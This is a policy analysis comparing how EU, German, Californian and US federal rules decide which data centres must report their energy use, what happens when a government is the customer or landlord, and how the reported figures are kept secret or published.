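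Thresholds based on installed equipment also mean that sites can stop having to report. A colocation building with 520 kilowatts of installed IT equipment would leave the EU's scope if one tenant removed 30 kilowatts of servers. Averages for small data centres would then change from year to year because different sites reported. A threshold based on IT design capacity avoids most of these changes, which is another reason to prefer EIA's unit.

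### All computing or only AI

The European and Californian rules and the EIA proposal apply regardless of what the machines compute. H.R. 9183 would cover only sites that house and operate equipment for training, fine-tuning or running AI models, or for their "deployment at scale". A site of the same size that only stored files and served web pages would not have to report, although it would put the same load on the grid.

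The bill's AI condition may exclude very few large sites. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. These include the systems that streaming services use to suggest films and banks use to detect fraud. The bill doesn't set a minimum share of computing that must be for AI, so a 60-megawatt streaming site might qualify because a few of its racks run AI. Its operator could argue that the words "at scale" exclude the site, but those words may apply only to deployment.

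Mixed sites raise the same problem. If one of the two AI buildings switched to ordinary cloud computing, the remaining AI building would have only 30 megawatts. But the bill's test applies to the whole group, which would still house AI equipment, so the better reading is that both buildings remain in scope. An operator could reasonably argue the opposite.

A threshold on chips or computing capacity would identify AI sites more directly, but it would have the same problems with number formats and ageing thresholds as the American proposal of 2024. For an energy report, the simplest solution is to drop the AI condition and ask every large site what its computers are used for. Some operators would find this hard to answer, but a wrong answer would affect only one entry on the form, not whether the site has to report.

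Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and that Barragán, the bill's co-lead, sits on one of the committees responsible. If the bill lapses, Democrats could therefore revise these definitions in a new bill.

### The three sites under each rule

| Rule | Server room | Colocation site | Two AI buildings |
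|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6179 | Reports | Reports | Report |
| Germany | Reports | Reports | Report |
| EU | Does not report | Reports | Report, as one data centre or two |
| Form EIA-872 | Does not report | Reports | Report, on one form or two |
| California | Does not report | Reports | Report |
| H.R. 9183 | Does not report | Does not report | Report, because the bill adds them together |

The insurer does not have to file for its server room in the EU because the room has 400 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is below the 500-kilowatt threshold. The room would need 640 kilowatts with cooling, so the insurer would have to file if the EU kept its threshold but included cooling, as Germany does.

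The colocation site is the easiest case. Five of the six rules cover it, however its operator measures its size. The sixth, H.R. 9183, does not, because the site's total draw would have to triple to reach 50 megawatts, whether or not its tenants run AI.

H.R. 9183 would not cover the two AI buildings if its test applied to each building separately, or if neither did any AI work. No other rule in the table depends on what the buildings compute.

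### Who files

The EU and California both require whoever runs the site to report. In a European colocation data centre, that is the colocation company, not the tenants who own the servers. In an enterprise data centre, the company that runs it files for itself. An insurer, for example, would report its own server room if the room were large enough.

AB 1577 requires the "owner or operator" to file, and defines that as whoever oversees "daily operations for the entire data center facility", regardless of which companies rent space or keep machines there. An investment fund that owns the building but leaves its management to someone else would not file. A cloud company that rents a whole building and runs its power and cooling would file as the operator.

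When one company files for the whole site, the authority has a single contact and doesn't count tenants' electricity twice. It also gets figures for cooling energy and distribution losses, which don't appear on tenants' own meters. If the hypothetical colocation site had 20 tenants, 20 partial reports would be harder to check than one full report.

The definition works less well if no single company runs the whole facility. A landlord might look after the power supply while its only tenant runs the cooling and the servers. Each could claim that the other was responsible for the "entire" facility. The Energy Commission could prevent this by letting the companies at a site agree on which of them files, and holding the owner responsible if they don't agree.

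The operator of a colocation site can read its own meters, but it depends on tenants for some of the annual figures California requires. The hardest to obtain is installed IT capacity in kilowatts. Suppose a site's tenants have contracts for 15 megawatts and have installed machines rated at 18, which together draw 12. The operator knows the 15 from its contracts and the 12 from its meters, but the law requires the 18, which the operator can't know without the tenants' equipment lists.

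The operator may not know about other equipment inside the racks either. AB 1577 calls for data on the refrigerants that cool the computers and on the capacity and chemistry of on-site energy storage, but some tenants bring their own cooling units, and some servers have batteries in the rack. The operator also can't see what the machines are computing, but California doesn't require that information.

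EU operators can fall back on rated IT load, and colocation operators may extrapolate their server figures from part of their tenants' machines. California's law has no such provision. It requires the commission to allow for reasonable delays in getting data from electricity suppliers and "intermediaries", but does not mention tenants or require them to provide data. Operators can add that requirement to new leases, but existing leases may last for years. In the meantime, the commission could accept contracted power as a substitute, as long as the form labels it as a substitute.

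H.R. 9183 is harder to apply to colocation because the operator has to know how its tenants use the site before it can tell whether it must report. The definition also requires a site to both house and operate AI infrastructure ("houses and operates"). A 60-megawatt colocation building houses its tenants' AI servers, but the tenants operate them. The company that runs the building could argue that it is exempt, and there might be no single tenant large enough to report in its place. Changing "and" to "or" would close that gap.

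The remaining option is for the utility to file the report, which Congress seems to have chosen in its December 2026 act. The utility only needs to know which customer the meter belongs to, not who runs the building, but its figures leave out electricity generated on site.

### Laws that cover large energy users in general

A data centre may also have to report under a law that isn't specific to data centres. In California, owners of commercial buildings or apartment blocks of 50,000 square feet or more must report the buildings' energy use every year. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the state may therefore already have figures for some data centres.

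Floor area is a poor measure of how much electricity a data centre uses. At 200 watts per square foot, 49,000 square feet of server halls would have an IT load of 9.8 megawatts but fall just below the 50,000-square-foot threshold for reporting. A 50,000-square-foot warehouse would have to report even though it might use less than a hundredth as much electricity. The building's owner must file the report, but at a colocation site the owner may not be the operator. An owner who obtains a trade secret exemption can leave out energy use.

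Other countries base the reporting threshold on annual energy. Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act of 2007 requires a company to report if one of its facilities uses or produces at least 100 terajoules a year, or if its corporate group reaches 200 terajoules. A hundred terajoules is about 27,800 megawatt-hours, equivalent to a constant draw of 3.2 megawatts over a year. The Act also sets thresholds for greenhouse gas emissions.

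The invented colocation site uses 147,168 megawatt-hours a year, or 530 terajoules, far above the Australian threshold. The AI buildings would use about 946 terajoules even at half capacity. The server room uses 3,364 megawatt-hours, or 12 terajoules, so it would not require a report by itself. But if the insurer's group used more than 200 terajoules in total, its report would have to include the server room's electricity.

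Under Japan's Energy Conservation Act, a company must report if all its sites together use energy equivalent to 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year. This is about 6,700 megawatt-hours of grid electricity at the conversion factor Japan has used since 2023. The insurer's server room uses about half of that, and its offices and branches could easily use the other half. The company would then have to report, even though the server room is below the data centre thresholds of the EU, EIA and California.

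These laws avoid several of the problems above because nobody has to decide what a data centre is, whether it runs AI, or whether two buildings belong together. Splitting a site in two doesn't exempt a company if its total energy use stays the same. A new data centre may not have to report for its first year or two, though, because it crosses an energy threshold only after it has used the energy.

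The disadvantage is that the authority may not be able to identify the data centres. If an insurer reports one total for its offices and server room, the authority can't tell how much energy each used, and there is no reason to include IT energy on a general energy form. A government can add questions for particular industries, as Japan did in 2022 when it set data centre companies a benchmark PUE of 1.4 under the same act. But it then still has to define a data centre.

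American law offers a similar route, because EIA's existing power covers major energy consumers in general. In the letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the senators ask for annual reports from data centres "and other large loads". Aluminium smelters and chip factories would then report too. That would help grid planners, because a megawatt of new demand needs the same power lines whoever uses it.

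### Low and high thresholds

California's AB 1577 still had a 500-kilowatt reporting threshold when it reached the Senate energy committee in June 2026. In its analysis, the committee warned that hospitals, universities, government offices and medium-sized businesses would have to report, and doubted that utilities had trouble planning for "loads as moderate as 500 kW". It recommended 10 megawatts, and the final law adopted that figure. The Assembly's earlier version counted only IT equipment towards the 500 kilowatts, while the final law counts the whole facility, so the threshold rose about 15-fold rather than 20-fold.

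The committee was right about the burden on ordinary businesses, but the new threshold undermines one of the bill's aims. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that California did not know how many data centres it had or where they were. The law will provide that information only for the largest ones. A city with a dozen 5-megawatt sites would get no data on their combined 60 megawatts of demand.

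The trade-off can be illustrated with a hypothetical country that has 1,000 sites with 0.5 megawatts of installed IT power each, 200 with 5 megawatts each and 20 with 60 megawatts each, for a total of 2,700 megawatts. Each report takes 8.7 hours, the time EIA expects for its own form.

| Threshold (installed IT power) | Sites that report | Share of installed IT power | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
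| 10 MW | 20 | 44% | 174 |
| 1 MW | 220 | 81% | 1,914 |
| 500 kW | 1,220 | 100% | 10,614 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 1 nearly doubles the share covered and adds 1,740 hours of work. Lowering it again to 500 kilowatts covers the last 19% but adds another 8,700 hours, mostly at companies whose main business isn't data centres. Proportions will differ in a real country, but small sites are usually numerous enough to produce the same pattern. For a national total, EIA's 1 megawatt threshold therefore looks like a better compromise than California's 10.

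A government could require small sites to register once with an address and a capacity, and only larger ones to file annual measurements. Statisticians would then have a complete list from which to sample the small sites. The European database already has a size category for data centres of 100 to 500 kilowatts, which is below the EU's reporting threshold, so it could hold these entries if a member state collected them.

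High thresholds also make it easier for developers to avoid reporting, because a site just below 50 megawatts is still a major project. A developer could build 49 megawatts at one address and another 49 a few kilometres away. An annual report alone is a weak reason to split a project, since a second substation costs millions of dollars and the form takes a few hours. The incentive grows if a legislature uses the same definition to decide who pays for the grid. The December 2026 act protects other customers from the costs of connecting data centre loads of 20 megawatts or more, and a developer just above that threshold might find a second connection cheaper than paying those connection costs.

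## How does a government customer change whether a commercial data centre must report?

Having a government customer can subject a commercial data centre to additional rules or exempt it from others. In the United States, the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 (FDCEA) made federal agencies accountable for some of the private sites, of any size, that held their computers. Those rules expired on 30 September 2026, and Congress does not appear to have renewed them. European and Californian laws exempt certain sites that serve defence or national security.

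### The Act and the memorandum

Congress passed the Act in December 2023 as part of the annual defence bill. It replaced an older programme for closing and merging surplus federal data centres. The Federal CIO Council, which brings together agencies' chief information officers, explains on its web page *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* that the Act instead told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set requirements for cybersecurity, resiliency and availability. OMB issued them as memorandum M-25-03 on 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office (Nextgov, *OMB releases last-minute data center guidance*, 2025).

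The memo applied to 24 agencies, including every cabinet department. Its author was Clare Martorana, then the Federal Chief Information Officer. As Martorana (2025), in *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, defined it, a data centre had to meet three conditions:

- It is a permanent or semi-permanent structure, or a dedicated space inside one, that operates persistently in a fixed location.
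- It houses IT equipment such as servers, mainframes, high-performance computers or storage devices.
- It actively hosts information or systems that other systems, or people on other devices, use.

The first condition excludes computers in a truck, and the third excludes a storeroom of switched-off servers. Martorana also excluded rooms that hold only supporting equipment, such as network gear, cabling or print servers. There was no minimum size, so a locked room with a single file server could qualify. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone had more than 258 data centres in 2025, many of them probably small.

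The memo covered only two categories of data centre. A site was "agency-operated" if an agency directly owned, operated or maintained it, and "contractor-operated" if a contractor did so on an agency's behalf. Both categories could include commercial sites. Martorana counted a building that an agency leased from a private landlord as agency-operated. A contractor-operated site could be a colocation building where the agency was one of many tenants.

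Most commercial cloud services were outside the rules. Martorana presumed that a private data centre was not covered if its only link to an agency was a cloud service sold to "a wide variety of customers". An agency could override this presumption for a particular site only if it found that the site was contractor-operated and that applying the rules there was practicable.

### How the duty reached private operators

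The memo bound only agencies, so an agency that needed electricity readings from a colocation operator had to get them through its contract, by adding a clause or relying on an existing one. If the contract had no such clause, the operator could refuse without breaking any law. OMB could press the agency to comply, but the memo gave it no power over the operator.

Agencies had until 14 January 2026 to meet the requirements at agency-operated sites. For contractor-operated sites, the deadline was that date or the first time the contract was renewed, extended or replaced after 14 January 2025, whichever came later. Even then, agencies had to comply only "to the greatest extent practicable". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023* (2023), the bill as introduced, already included a delay for contractors, covering a contractor's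 site only once the agency had extended its contract or signed a new one.

The length of a contract could therefore decide whether the rules ever covered a site. A five-year colocation contract signed by an agency in November 2024, for example, would come up for renewal in November 2029, three years after the rules expired, so the site would never have been covered. US agencies often sign for one year instead, with options to extend. If the agency had done that and used its first option in November 2025, this would probably have counted as an extension, and the deadline would have been 14 January 2026. The rules would then have bound the agency for only eight and a half months.

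### What the rules required

Two of the memo's five requirements dealt with energy. Under the first, agencies had to use automated tools to manage every new data centre, including tools that tracked its electricity use. For existing sites, Martorana recommended such tools only where they were cost-effective.

Agencies also had to consider energy and water when they planned a new data centre or substantially upgraded an old one. They had to arrange an assessment by specialists certified in data centre energy efficiency and consider the recommendations, but could reject them. This suited colocation fairly well, because an agency could use the specialists' advice to choose between competing sites.

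The remaining requirements covered central control of data centre decisions, reliable service, and information and physical security. Agencies had to report to OMB on their compliance, and OMB would publish some of the answers. Agencies also had to notify OMB and two congressional committees in writing about decisions on new data centres that counted as major acquisitions, though each agency could choose when to do so.

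The memo did not require agencies to report their annual electricity use, PUE, water use or a list of chips. Agencies needed electricity readings for their monitoring tools but did not have to share them. In 2016, under the older programme, OMB had set a PUE target of 1.5 for existing federal data centres, so the 2025 memo was weaker on efficiency.

Martorana's memo placed its duties on agencies and had no requirement about where the electricity came from. Some press accounts make the rules sound stronger. Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September* (2026) lists sustainable energy sources among the requirements and describes the Act as setting standards for companies. The confusion may come from the original bill, which called for high standards of "cybersecurity, resiliency, availability, and sustainability", according to DatacenterDynamics' *CBO finds no additional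 costs from Federal Data Center Enhancement Act 2023* (2023). The CIO Council's summary of the enacted law names only the first three.

### Four commercial sites under the memo

The four sites in the table are all privately owned, but the memo treated them very differently.

| Site | Category | When the agency had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Building leased by an agency | Agency-operated | By 14 January 2026 |
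| Shared colocation hall | Contractor-operated | By 14 January 2026 or the first renewal, whichever was later |
| General cloud region | Presumed to be outside the rules | Never, unless the agency overrode the presumption |
| Cloud region built only for government | Contractor-operated if it served a single agency, unclear if it served many | As for the colocation hall, if covered |

The clearest case is an agency that rents a whole building. It usually pays the electricity bill and can read the meter. If the landlord runs the power and cooling as part of the rent, the agency has to ask for the readings, and the lease determines whether the landlord must supply them. The agency's deadline did not depend on the lease's renewal date.

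A lease and a colocation contract can both give an agency space in someone else's building. An agency that leased a hall directly had a firm deadline, but one that bought the same hall as a colocation service could argue that the later deadline applied and that it had to do only what was practicable.

For **the colocation hall**, the question is how much of the building counts. Suppose an agency has 200 kilowatts of servers in a locked cage at the invented colocation site. The servers use 1,752 megawatt-hours a year, or 2,453 with overhead, at the site's PUE of 1.4. The figure with overhead is about 1.7% of the 147,168 megawatt-hours the whole site uses.

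The cage is probably the data centre under the memo, because it is a "dedicated space" that meets all three conditions. The 2023 bill supports this reading, since it covered a contractor's data centre "or portion thereof". If so, the agency would have needed readings for its cage and some information about the cooling and backup power that served it, but would have had no reason to ask about the other 98% of the site. If the agency moved out, the site would fall outside the rules, even though it would draw almost as much power as before.

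The general cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud provider runs as one unit, was outside the rules because its operator was not running it on the agency's behalf. This presumption is sensible for an individual agency, whose work may move between the buildings from one hour to the next. It would also make little sense for two dozen agencies each to send in their own energy specialists. But OMB could have asked the provider to file a single energy report for all of them. The government already handles cloud security this way through a programme called FedRAMP, under which many agencies can rely on one assessment of a service.

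A government-only region is the hardest case, and Martorana did not discuss it. A company that built a region for the Defense Department alone would not be selling to a wide variety of customers, so the presumption would not apply. The site would also be contractor-operated, because the company would be running it on the department's behalf.

Most government regions have more customers than that, and may serve dozens of federal agencies as well as states, cities and defence contractors. A provider could call this a wide variety of customers, while an agency could reply that the region would not exist without the government. The agency's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because few of the region's customers could object to government conditions. The memo also left out the Central Intelligence Agency, which is not one of the 24 agencies, so it would not have covered a region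 that served only the CIA.

The European rules treat all four sites alike. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, the operator of any site large enough must report unless the defence exemption applies. The regulation defines "colocation customer" and "co-hosting customer" but requires neither to report. A ministry that rents a cage in a Frankfurt data centre does not add to the operator's obligations.

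### What agencies filed

The agencies reported to OMB in July 2025, and the Federal CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Report* reproduces their answers in a table. Eighteen agencies had data centres that the rules covered, and three had none. The rows for Health and Human Services, the Small Business Administration and the Agency for International Development are blank.

The published table covers central decision-making, reliability and physical security. It has no column for electricity or water, and it doesn't list individual sites. The only mention of PUE is from the Department of Homeland Security, which says its main data centre has improved its PUE "over the past decade or more" but gives no figure. OMB may have collected more than it published, but nobody outside the government could use these filings to estimate federal computing's electricity use.

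Homeland Security's entry is the most informative about commercial sites. The department's main data centre belongs to NASA, and the department also rents colocation space from companies such as Equinix. It admitted that some of these sites might not fully meet the requirements. It had incomplete information about them because some of its offices had bought space outside its central contract.

The department's chief information officer had to review IT purchases above $2.5 million, but smaller colocation deals could escape that review. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt a month, $2.5 million would rent about a megawatt for a year. A department could therefore occupy enough space to meet the size threshold in the Energy Information Administration's proposed survey without its chief information officer knowing. Agencies can't report sites they have lost track of, so even a much better form would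 have missed some of them.

Thirteen months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the agencies' documents. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that 21 agencies had data centres. This fits the earlier count if all three blank rows should have been "yes".

| Requirement | Agencies' own answers, July 2025 | GAO's assessment, August 2026 |
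|---|---|---|
| Central decisions | 11 yes, 7 partly | 10 fully, 11 partly |
| Monitoring with automated tools | Not in the published table | 10 fully, 9 partly, 2 not at all |
| Energy and water in planning | Not in the published table | 5 partly, out of the 5 with new data centres |
| Reliable service | 7 fully, 10 partly, 1 not at all | 2 fully, 19 partly |
| Security | 14 yes, 4 partly (physical security only) | 4 fully, 17 partly (physical and information security) |

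The row on reliable service shows that self-reporting can mislead. Seven agencies claimed in 2025 that their controls were fully in place. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) lists only two agencies that satisfied GAO, the Department of Justice and the Social Security Administration. Social Security was among the seven, but Justice had described its own controls as partial. The other six agencies that claimed full controls did not satisfy GAO, though they were not necessarily being dishonest, because GAO's test was wider than the question on the form.

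GAO similarly found that agencies' documents did not always support their claims to use automated monitoring tools. For a commercial site, an agency could quickly check such a claim against the operator's meter logs if the contract gave it access to them.

The energy requirement hardly took effect, because it applied only to new data centres and 16 of the 21 agencies told GAO that they had none. That number seems high, since Martorana's definition of "new" included existing sites with substantial upgrades to their power supply, cooling or IT equipment. Over 19 months, more than five large agencies would probably have replaced a good part of their servers or cooling somewhere. Agencies may have taken "substantially" to mean something close to a rebuild. If so, very few commercial halls with federal tenants can have had an energy assessment under the memo.

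### The rules lapsed

Martorana's requirements expired on 30 September 2026, and the provisions of the Act they were based on expired on 1 October. GAO therefore recommended that Congress renew the Act or replace it with one that accounts for the growth of AI, and made no recommendations to the agencies.

Congress had at least two chances to extend the FDCEA. An amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June 2026 would have moved the expiry date to 2031 and added requirements to protect water supplies, including use of the most water-efficient cooling. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted on 2 August, would have extended many expiring laws until 11 December, but not the FDCEA. Those laws included the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 proposal on AI computing. GAO treated the FDCEA as expired in mid-November,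 and there is no sign of an extension since.

The lapse was expected. Gizmodo's *US Government Reportedly Allowing Federal Data Center Rules to Expire* relayed a report by WIRED in June that neither the administration nor Congress had a replacement ready. An employee of the General Services Administration told WIRED that no data centre policy had ever expired without years of work on a successor. There was an earlier gap, when the older programme ended in September 2022 and agencies had no new requirements until January 2025. But senators had proposed a successor bill two months before that programme ended, which supports the employee's point.

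The expiry did not cancel existing contracts. If a colocation operator agreed in 2025 to give an agency monthly electricity readings, it still has to supply them until the contract ends. Agencies can keep asking for such clauses, and a chief information officer who found the readings useful probably will. But OMB no longer requires them to, and agencies no longer have to report on their compliance.

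A separate federal law for the military does not appear to have an expiry date. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set efficiency targets for the department's 50 data centres with the highest annual power use, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's archive of laws. To identify those 50, the department would need to collect figures on how much power its data centres use. New military data centres must also meet energy and water standards. The targets cover data centres "of the Department of Defense", which may not include a commercial hall where the department rents a few racks.

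### The government as landlord

The US government is also offering land to data centre companies, which gives it a different kind of leverage over them. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* evaluates 12 military sites that the government has offered for lease and compares them with 17 Department of Energy sites. A one-gigawatt data centre would need major new power supplies at nearly all of them.

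Even while it was in force, M-25-03 would not normally have covered a data centre on such a site, because the agency would own only the land and the company would run the data centre for its own customers. The agency could still write a reporting duty into the lease, as a customer can in a purchase contract. RAND recommends asking bidders how they will keep the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A lease could go further and require hourly meter readings as proof.

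Leases of this kind could reach the largest sites, which purchasing contracts mostly miss. One gigawatt is about 60 times what the hypothetical colocation site draws. But the government doesn't seem to be moving toward using leases this way. According to Straight Arrow News, an executive order of July 2025 sped up building on federal land and removed a requirement that developers there plan for sustainable use of energy and water.

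### Exemptions for defence and security

The reporting duty in Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive does not apply to data centres that serve exclusively defence and civil protection. The Commission's 2024 regulation does not repeat this exemption in its articles. Read alone, the regulation would require the operator of a purely military site to report to the European database, even though the directive excuses that operator from publishing anything. The better reading is that the exemption covers both reporting to the database and publishing, because the directive set up the database for sites that Article 12 obliges to report.

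The word "exclusively" makes the exemption all or nothing. Suppose a defence ministry rents 90% of a European building the size of the invented colocation site, and civilian companies rent the rest. The operator must report all 147,168 megawatt-hours, including the ministry's share. If the ministry took over the civilian companies' space, none of that energy would appear in the database, even though the building used as much as before.

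The argument for an exemption is that electricity readings can reveal sensitive information. A sudden rise at a known military site, for example, might show that a new system had started up. But the Commission and national governments already have to keep each site's figures confidential, so the exemption mainly prevents leaks and stops officials without security clearance from seeing the figures. A defence ministry could address both risks by collecting the figures itself and passing on only a combined total. Statisticians would then have a complete national figure that didn't reveal individual sites, although in a country with only one or two such sites, even the combined total might reveal too much.

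California's reporting law, AB 1577, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts national security facilities that are publicly owned and publicly funded. The natural reading is that a site must be both. A private company that leased a 15-megawatt building to the Navy would then still have to report, because the building is privately owned, even though public money pays the rent. In the EU, the same building would be exempt if it served only the Navy.

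The federal government owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and a private company runs it. The laboratory's status as a government site brought its El Capitan supercomputer under the federal rules but keeps it out of the state's. El Capitan, built for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts, three times California's threshold, but the state's exemption seems to have been written for sites like this. The federal memo covered the laboratory through the Department of Energy and listed high-performance computers by name.

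### How much purchasing power can achieve

Purchasing conditions are attractive mainly because a government can use them without a general law on data centres. The operator agrees to the terms, so it has little ground to sue, unlike the cryptocurrency miners who stopped a compulsory federal survey in 2024. The cost to government also looks small, since the Congressional Budget Office expected the FDCEA's costs to be "negligible", according to DatacenterDynamics. However, operators may raise their prices to recover the cost of extra metering.

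An agency can also use a contract to obtain figures that are hard to collect through a general survey. It knows which machines it has in a colocation hall, so it could combine that list with the operator's readings to work out how efficiently its computers run. Other tenants may benefit too, because once the operator has installed meters to satisfy an agency, it has readings for the cooling plant that everyone in the building shares. In Europe, a public buyer will be able to ask for the new efficiency label instead of negotiating for each figure.

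Operators also risk losing a government contract, which seems to have mattered more than legal duties in the Texas surveys. An agency has the most leverage before it signs, because moving its servers once they are running is slow and expensive, and the operator knows that. An agency that forgets to ask for electricity readings then may wait years for another good opportunity, so Congress was right to tie the American rules to contract renewals.

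An agency also has less influence when it is a small customer. The agency in the example rents 1.7% of its building, and an operator with a waiting list of other tenants could turn it down. Cloud providers depend on agencies even less. Federal spending on cloud contracts has grown over the past decade from $2.3 billion to more than $10 billion a year, according to GAO figures in FedScoop's *Outdated, conflicting guidance causes cloud procurement problems, watchdog says*, while Amazon's cloud division had sales of about $108 billion in 2024. Agencies that negotiated together would be a large customer, but not one that any provider depends on.

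The growth in cloud spending also weakened the rules, because each time an agency moved work from its own servers to a general cloud service, that work went from a site the memo covered to one presumed to be outside it. MeriTalk's *Federal IT Leaders Outline Cloud, AI, and Network Priorities for 2027* reports that the Army Corps of Engineers plans to cut its data centres from four to two and eventually run none. The Corps wants to use the Army's shared facilities, which the memo would still have covered. The Navy has already moved the everyday computing of hundreds of thousands of users to the cloud. If Congress revives the Act and keeps the cloud presumption, the Act will cover a shrinking share of federal computing.

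Purchasing conditions are least suited to producing a national total, because the sites they cover share only a customer. The American rules covered a room with one federal file server but not two 30-megawatt AI buildings with no government contract, which could draw tens of thousands of times as much power. The largest AI campuses mostly serve their owners or a few AI developers. A company that sold its AI models to agencies as a general cloud service would also have benefited from the presumption, wherever it trained the models.

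A government that wants to know how much electricity the country's data centres use therefore needs a rule that requires operators to report based on the size of the facility. Purchasing conditions can add detail about the government's own share, which a survey of whole buildings does not separate out. To get that detail, Congress would have to require agencies to report the annual electricity use of their computers, which the 2025 memo did not do. The requirement would have to include computers in rented space and, as far as providers can estimate it, in the cloud.

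## Who sees the reports, and what happens when an operator does not file?

A town council can use a nearby data centre's reported electricity figure only if it is published or shared with the council. Under most rules in force or close to taking effect, each site's figures are kept secret and only totals or averages are published.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees or would see |
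|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 12 | In force since October 2023, applied through national laws | Each site's figures, except trade secrets |
| EU regulation 2024/1364 | In force since June 2024 | National and EU totals and averages |
| EU rating scheme | Adopted 21 September 2026, not yet in force | A label for each site, without its total electricity use |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposal of 27 November 2026 | Totals and averages |
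| California's AB 1577 | Signed 21 September 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised totals |
| H.R. 9183 | Bill, introduced June 2026 | Each filing, except confidential commercial information |
| H.R. 10950 | Bill, introduced 29 October 2026 | "Comprehensive information" on existing and proposed sites |

### Two conflicting European rules

The EU directive generally requires data centre information to be published unless it is a trade secret. But Article 5(5) of the European Commission's 2024 regulation treats every figure an operator files for an individual site as confidential, even if publishing it would harm no one. EUDCA finds the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and expects each country to choose between them.

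The secrecy duty applies to the Commission and national governments but not to operators, so Germany can require operators to publish their own figures. Inside Energy & Environment, a law firm's blog, argues that the duty also covers figures authorities collect through a national reporting scheme. On that reading, a resident could look up a site's electricity use on the operator's website, but the authority could not supply the figure if the operator had failed to publish it.

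The European database publishes nine figures for the EU and for each country. According to EUDCA, the database also breaks down the four efficiency ratios by size and type of data centre. InfoCom reports that under the rating scheme text adopted in September, site data would remain confidential except for what appears on the label.

### How the secrecy clause came about

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the clause to two submissions from early 2024. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, already limited publication to data "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same new article, which would make all data on individual sites confidential. The final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste,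 govern*, the passage in the preamble that justifies the secrecy also came from the lobbying documents.

The Commission was only partly right when it told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The December draft limited what the Commission would publish, while the added article also affects how officials answer requests for the data. It places every figure under the commercial exceptions in two EU laws, one on access to documents and one on environmental information. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures confidential.

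Microsoft says it supports more transparency but wants to protect "confidential business information". Sources close to the Commission said operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But compliance has been poor even with the figures kept secret. By April 2026, only about 770 sites had reported, 36% of those required to. That implies about 2,140 sites had to report and nearly 1,400 had not. Publishing the figures might have reduced reporting further, but penalties for not filing would address the problem more directly than secrecy.

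Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam wants authorities to decide case by case what deserves protection. The EU's law on environmental information supports her position by requiring authorities to weigh the public interest in each case. It also bars them from using commercial reasons to withhold information on emissions into the environment. Exhaust from a site's own generators would probably count as emissions. Whether grid electricity use counts is less clear, because the emissions come from power plants elsewhere.

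In May 2026 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to delete the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The Commission kept it in September, apart from the exception for labels.

Journalists have now filed a formal complaint about the clause. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), they requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. They accuse the Commission of "stonewalling". On 30 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* that they had complained to the committee that oversees compliance with the Aarhus Convention. The committee can only make findings and recommendations, and it works slowly. After a 2008 complaint about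 access to the EU's courts, the EU did not change the law until 2021.

### Secrecy and publication in the United States

The American survey would protect operators' answers even more strictly. According to Voltgrid News, EIA plans to publish only combined results from Form EIA-872 and to collect the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Under this law, an agency may use the data only for statistics, and an employee who wilfully discloses a company's answers faces up to five years in prison.

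This protection probably makes operators more willing to answer truthfully, but it also rules out some uses that people want. EIA could not give a state regulator the figures for one site. It also could not tell senators which companies had broken the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, though they wanted a compulsory survey partly to find this out. The law allows EIA to release a company's answers if the company consents, but when ERCOT asked developers in Texas for similar permission, few seemed willing to give it.

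H.R. 9183, by contrast, would make filings public except for confidential commercial information. If operators could label their own electricity use confidential without challenge, the public would learn little more from the filings than from EIA's survey.

H.R. 10950, the Data Center Oversight Act, would go further by requiring operators to disclose who owns each site, how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that could fall on other customers, according to Edwards (2026) in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*. EIA would publish the information. Operators would also have to state whether a site's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had such an agreement, according to *Transparency*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a policy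 research group. Officials in those places may know things about a project that they can't tell residents.

### How a total can reveal a site

Publishing only totals does not always keep a site's figures secret. Suppose the invented data centre and the invented colocation site are the only two in a county, and the authority publishes their combined use, 215,496 megawatt-hours. The colocation operator knows its own site used 147,168, so it can subtract that from the total to get the other site's exact consumption, 68,328. The other operator can do the same. Residents know neither site's figure and can't work them out from the total, so competitors learn more from its publication than the community does.

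Statistical agencies usually guard against this with a minimum group size, often three. The European database shows nothing for a category with fewer than three data centres, according to EUDCA. In a group of three, an operator that subtracts its own figure learns only the sum of the other two. But the European rule counts data centres, not companies, so a company that ran two of the three sites could work out the third site's figure exactly.

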